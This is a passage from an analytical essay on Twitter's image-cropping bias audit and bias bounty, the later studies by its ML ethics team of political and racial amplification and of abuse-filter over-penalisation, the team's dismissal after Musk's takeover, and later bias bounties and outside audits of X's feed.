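The dispute over group size is more evenly balanced. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, objected that extra points for harms that affected more people would discourage entrants from looking for harms to small groups, which often suffer the worst harms. Twitter's best answer is the severity factor, which favoured harms to people marginalised in more than one way. If two otherwise equal entries start with 20 points, and one gets a factor of 1.2 for affecting many people while the other gets 1.0, they score 24 and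 20. The second entry can still match the first, but it needs a severity factor 20% higher to do so. The prize for the finding about wheelchairs shows that entries about minorities could win, but not which harms entrants decided not to look for.

Entrants to Twitter's bias bounty could publish their findings after a set period without the company's approval. These terms were better than is usual in the security field, where companies can typically stop hackers from publishing what they find. The League's report recommends guaranteeing some form of public disclosure, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022), so this part of the contest met the critics' own standard.

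### The choice of the cropper

Kayser-Bril praised the experiment but called the cropper a "relatively unimportant algorithm". Users could already test it by posting pictures, while Twitter kept closed its systems for ordering the timeline and targeting advertisements. Kenway and colleagues also judged the cropper a low-risk choice. Users had already exposed its faults, Twitter had published its own findings and partly retired the software, and the code was open, so Twitter gave away no secrets by holding the contest.

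Calling the software "unimportant" goes a little far, since it chose what some 200 million daily users saw in previews. Its low risk also helped make the contest possible. Tech Brew reports that the earlier release of the code eased worries inside Twitter about trade secrets, and a team with four weeks to prepare might never have got permission to open the timeline algorithm. It is reasonable for a company to try out a new kind of audit on a system where criticism would do it little harm.

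But Twitter never held another public bias bounty, which weakens the defence that the contest was a trial run. Chowdhury hoped for a permanent programme, while Twitter described the contest in its rules as a one-off.

Kulynych identified a deeper obstacle, which is that algorithmic harm often comes from a system's design rather than from a mistake. An algorithm that spreads clickbait to keep people engaged may be doing what the company wants, so the company has no bug to fix. Twitter could easily give up its cropper because its business did not depend on it. A voluntary bounty is least likely to reach the systems the business did depend on, such as the timeline and the advertising system.

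### Who caused the change

When the bounty opened, Twitter's apps had been showing most single pictures whole for nearly three months. Several accounts nevertheless credit Twitter's own scrutiny with ending the cropping. Verma and colleagues describe the release of the code and the bounty first, then the confirmation of bias, and finally Twitter's decision to stop using the algorithm for most previews. They conclude that Twitter found and fixed a problem by embracing outside scrutiny.

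Other accounts give the audit the credit. Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination?* reports that Twitter's tests found a preference for white faces and that "as a result" it let users crop their own pictures. The audit came out about eight months after the complaints and two weeks after the changes of May 2021, but Twitter's retrospective on the bounty places it "shortly" after the complaints and before those changes. Marketplace's *Twitter wants bounty hunters to help fix its image-cropping algorithm* puts the partial shutdown before the bounty and credits both the company and people on the internet with finding the bias.

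The audit's unpublished findings might still have influenced the trial of uncropped pictures in March 2021. No public evidence shows whether they did, or whether the trial would have gone ahead anyway.

The users' claim is stronger, because Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping only thirteen days after Madland's post. The only test Twitter had described by then had found no bias, so new internal measurements are very unlikely to have prompted the promise. Public complaints are the most likely cause, helped by the fact that Twitter's chief design officer already preferred whole pictures.

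Research on user-driven audits, in which ordinary users test a system and compare what they find, supports this view. Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos, Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that users can detect harms that formal audits miss, using the Twitter cropper as one of their cases. Their preprint dates from May 2021, the same month as Twitter's audit, so it is a parallel account of the controversy, not an assessment of how the company handled it.

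Twitter's cropper shows both the strength and the weakness of their idea. Users' tests were enough to get a promise from Twitter, but the results conflicted and did not show whether the bias was systematic.

If publicity was the main cause, the case is weaker evidence for self-auditing as a remedy than Verma and colleagues suggest. Another company could copy Twitter's audit and bounty and still keep a harmful system if nobody outside was already complaining about it. Lopez proposes interviewing Twitter's former researchers about the conflicts inside the company. The interviews could also establish whether anyone planning the March trial had seen the audit's results.

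## The audit in the history of Twitter's ethics team

The cropping audit was the META team's first prominent publication. The team then studied systems that mattered more to Twitter's business, until Twitter laid off almost the entire team in November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company.

### The launch and the team's authority

Twitter announced Responsible Machine Learning, a programme that META would lead, on 14 April 2021, Rappler reported. Marketing Magazine lists its four aims: responsibility for algorithmic decisions, fair outcomes, openness about how Twitter reached those decisions, and more choice for users. Four months earlier, Google had parted with Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its ethical AI team, and Wired noted that people were asking whether such teams could be independent inside a company. Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021.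 She praised Twitter's approach, according to The Next Web.

Twitter promised three analyses in the "upcoming months". One would test the cropper for racial and gender bias, another would compare how the home timeline treated racial groups, and the last would examine recommendations of political content in seven countries. Twitter released all three, but the study of race and the timeline did not appear until November 2022.

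Rumman Chowdhury probably joined Twitter in February 2021, though accounts differ. The Next Web gave that date at the time of the launch, and it fits Chowdhury's remark in June that she had been in the role for about three months. Platformer wrote in November 2021 that she had arrived "a year ago". Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021) says that Twitter hired her team two months after she founded Parity, an auditing startup, in November 2020, which points to January. By February, Twitter had already promised to change its cropping and the researchers had collected their photographs. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that the company's response to the complaints "all pre-dated me" and had impressed her.

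Twitter never made clear whether META could overrule a product team. It wrote that the team's findings might lead it to remove an algorithm but might not always produce visible changes. When Wired asked who would decide that an algorithm was too unfair to use, a spokesperson said that teams from across the company made such decisions, but did not say who had the final word.

Chowdhury's description of META suggests that its role was advisory. She wanted her staff to be "trusted consultants". The people responsible for a model would answer questions used to classify it as high, medium or low risk, and META would then help them test it. She said that she had regular access to senior managers and would be disappointed if her job were only to publish papers. But even with that access, a team with this remit could change a product only if the people in charge of it agreed.

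META's influence is hard to judge. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said in Wired's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter's 'Ethical AI' Team* that any impact inside the company was "hard to discern from the outside". Gizmodo (2022) credits the team's research with "real changes", but its example is the end of automatic cropping, which Twitter had promised before the audit began.

### Later studies

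The political study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), came out in October 2021. It used an experiment Twitter had been running since 2016, when the company began to rank tweets by predicted relevance. Twitter had kept a random 1% of users on the old timeline, which showed tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers compared how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts between April and August 2020, before Chowdhury joined. An amplification of 0% means ranking made no difference to the size of the audience, and 100% means it doubled the audience.

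In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the difference was not significant. But when the researchers measured politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification.

The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each of two parties has two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 different people on the old timeline, so that each party reaches 200. Ranking then doubles every politician's audience. If one party's politicians now reach the same 200 people, that party still reaches 200, while the other party reaches 400 if its politicians have separate audiences. The result of the political study, like those of the cropping tests, therefore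 depended on what the researchers chose to count.

It differed from the cropping audit in other ways. Huszár and colleagues did not establish the cause of the disparity or propose a change to the algorithm. Jutta Williams, META's product lead, told Platformer that the ranking algorithm "can be saved", whereas Yee and colleagues had wanted the cropper removed. Twitter had no equally simple replacement for ranking that it was willing to give everyone.

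Two of the cropping audit's three researchers helped write the promised study of race and the timeline, *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022). Twitter did not record its users' race, so the team assigned tens of millions of American users to counties by location and compared the results with census data. They divided the number of times people saw each user's tweets in ranked timelines by the product of the user's tweets and followers, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. They called users "amplified" if their score was above the national median.

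In the version that gave more weight to counties with more Twitter users, the share of amplified users was about 1.5 percentage points lower in counties where the white share of the population was ten points higher. It was about 0.5 points higher where the Black share was ten points higher. Belli and colleagues describe the second link as not significant, but their 95% confidence interval for it excludes zero. The link is still weak, since the Black share accounted for less than 1% of the variation between counties.

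These figures don't measure how the timeline treated Black or white users because, as the researchers point out, all the amplified users in a county with many Black residents might be white. They also did not control for whether a county was urban or rural, which could affect both its racial make-up and its visibility. As in the cropping audit, the researchers are sceptical of parity. They question the assumption that every county should have the same share of amplified users, and note that some groups use Twitter for conversations not meant for a wide audience.

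The closest successor to the cropping audit examined a model that Twitter used to keep borderline abusive tweets from being recommended to people who did not follow the author. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, looked for harmless tweets that this model flagged. They trained a second, simpler model to predict these mistakes from the words in a tweet, then read through the 350 most predictive words. The list included "gay", "muslim" and "queer", as well as reclaimed slurs and words such as "racist" that people use when objecting to abuse.

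This method avoided two weaknesses of the cropping audit because it did not require the researchers to know anyone's race or gender or to decide in advance which groups to compare. The researchers cite the cropping audit among evidence that auditors often miss serious problems until the public complains. Their own method is likely to miss words that only a small community uses, because such words are unlikely to rank among the strongest predictors.

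The researchers then tried to fix the model by adding about 46,000 tweets containing the affected words to its training data. To measure the effect, they estimated how often the model scored an abusive tweet without a given word above a harmless tweet with it. The gap in this rate between the best and worst words fell from 0.317 to 0.264. Results improved for some words and worsened for others, and they could not explain why. They called the gains minimal and asked for regular audits, consultation with the affected communities and more control for users. User control had also been the cropping audit's main recommendation, but here it was meant to supplement a filter that the researchers considered necessary.

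### The takeover and the dismissal

In November 2021, Casey Newton praised META's openness in Platformer but warned that "teams like this are fragile". He had seen them shrink amid budget cuts or disappear in reorganisations, and wrote that META's long-term future was "not assured". Twitter was already unsettled before Musk made his offer. Jack Dorsey stepped down as chief executive, also in November 2021, in what The Verge's *Twitter had a new plan to fight extremism* calls a tumultuous change of leadership.

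Futurism's *Shooting Feet* reports that Chowdhury told Wired shortly before the layoffs that her team had instructions, "in no uncertain terms, not to rock the boat". Members of the team nevertheless hurried to publish internal studies before the sale closed, because they expected Musk to cut the team. Business Insider, summarising Wired's interviews with six former employees, quotes one of them: "We can stick a flag in the ground and say it exists." The study of the abuse model appeared in October 2022, the month the sale closed, which is consistent with this account, but the county study came out in November, after the sale.

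The layoffs began on the evening of Thursday 3 November. Chowdhury posted a screenshot that appeared to show her locked out of her work email, with the words "Happy layoff eve!" Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager, wrote that the team was gone, and the researcher Kristian Lum wrote that Twitter had let everyone go "minus one". Gizmodo found similar posts from about half a dozen team members. Twitter did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions about META. The company's email to all staff gave a general reason for the layoffs, the need to put Twitter "on a healthy path". Reports at the time said the company was cutting around half of its roughly 7,500 employees.

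Former staff suspected other motives. Chowdhury said, in a quotation published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she became a fellow, that people mistook the scientific work of ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda". Her essay for The Atlantic, *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside*, presents the takeover as a case of unchecked power in technology. She saw these events first-hand but took no part in deciding whom to dismiss.

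Twitter cut half its staff but all except one member of META, which is unlikely to be chance, so somebody probably chose to close the team as a unit. Twitter also closed its whole human rights team. The decision to close META could reflect hostility to its work, or a plan to save money by keeping the staff who ran the product. Technology companies without a new owner were making similar cuts. VentureBeat reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, dismissed an entire research team of about 50 people working on machine learning infrastructure the following week. By March 2023, Fortune (2023) was describing AI ethics teams as among the first to be cut when the industry turned to efficiency. The public evidence does not settle which motive mattered more at Twitter.

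### What survived

The team's papers and the timeline study's data for 3,099 counties remained public. Some of the team's research continued elsewhere. While still at Twitter, Lum, Chowdhury, Tomo Lazovich and others had proposed measuring how unequally attention was spread across all users, which does not require knowing anyone's race or gender. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich, Lum and colleagues (2024) tested whether this measure could replace comparisons between groups.

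The researchers analysed 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 175,000 people whose accounts another project had matched to American voter records. They had to measure attention by likes and retweets, because only Twitter knew how many people had seen each tweet. On days when attention was more unequal overall, the average gaps between demographic groups tended to be larger, with correlations of up to 0.78. Overall inequality was less strongly correlated with the gap between the best- and worst-placed groups.

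The bias bounty survived in altered form. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* identifies four later programmes:

- **Bias Buccaneers (2022):** Organisers of Twitter's contest founded this nonprofit and offered $16,000 for models that labelled synthetic faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age. The survey found no published results.
- **US Department of Defense (2024):** Contestants looked for bias in a chatbot built on an open-source language model, for $24,000 in prizes. The winner found discrimination against pregnant women and a tendency to assume that senior officers were men.
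- **Bugcrowd (2024):** This security company sells private contests to organisations that want their AI systems tested.
- **Humane Intelligence (2024):** Chowdhury's nonprofit ran contests on harmful chatbot answers, extremist images and the choice of sites for planting trees, with prizes of about $10,000 each.

Humane Intelligence also set tasks for beginners, which addressed a complaint that bounties favour people who can code. But its contests gave entrants datasets rather than access to a company's model, and Bias Buccaneers asked its entrants to build a new model rather than find harm in an existing one. Twitter's contest had been unusual because the company let entrants examine its own product.

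The market research firm Forrester predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties in 2022. The survey, published in October 2025, concluded that Twitter was still the only company to have held one for its own AI tool. Its search covered English-language material through November 2024, so it cannot rule out a later contest.

### X after META

Under Musk, Twitter's main step toward openness was to release code. In 2023 it published code for the "For You" feed, its ranked timeline. A former executive told Fortune (2023) that releasing an algorithm without the data used to train it was "completely dishonest". According to Slashdot's *Elon Musk*, the release left out key details and the company did not keep the code updated. In January 2026 Musk promised to open X's new algorithm within seven days.

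Reading part of a ranking system's code is different from auditing it, because the code alone does not reveal whose tweets the system promotes. That depends on live information about what users do, whereas outsiders could test the cropping model by running it on their own pictures. Twitter also made the ranking system harder to test from outside by ending the data access that many researchers had relied on, as The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) describes.

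Outside researchers kept testing the timeline anyway. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared users' ranked and chronological timelines and found that ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) adapted Huszár and colleagues' amplification measure for the 2024 US election and found that the feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts each favoured prominent users from their own side.

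*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined why the right gained more, a question Huszár and colleagues had left open. Using real users' timelines from before Twitter became X, it found that the pattern fitted two explanations better than a preference for right-wing politics: right-leaning accounts may post more agitating material, and some received attention from Musk.

External audits can therefore replace part of what META did, but they cannot recreate its best tool, the random 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline for years, because only the company can decide who sees which feed. This is a strong reason to want companies to audit themselves, and it is also why an owner who stops those audits does lasting damage.

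META depended on management's goodwill even before Twitter was taken over and lost half its workforce. Managers let the team publish unflattering results, but nothing in its published remit obliged them to act on its findings. Twitter's takeover is an extreme case and would alone be weak evidence about ordinary companies, but Google broke with Gebru and Mitchell without a change of owner. A legal duty to keep a comparison group and give independent researchers access to it would have protected the timeline studies better than a sympathetic owner could. Without such a duty, company auditors are safest releasing data and working code with each study, as the cropping team did, because a later owner cannot easily take back what others have copied.
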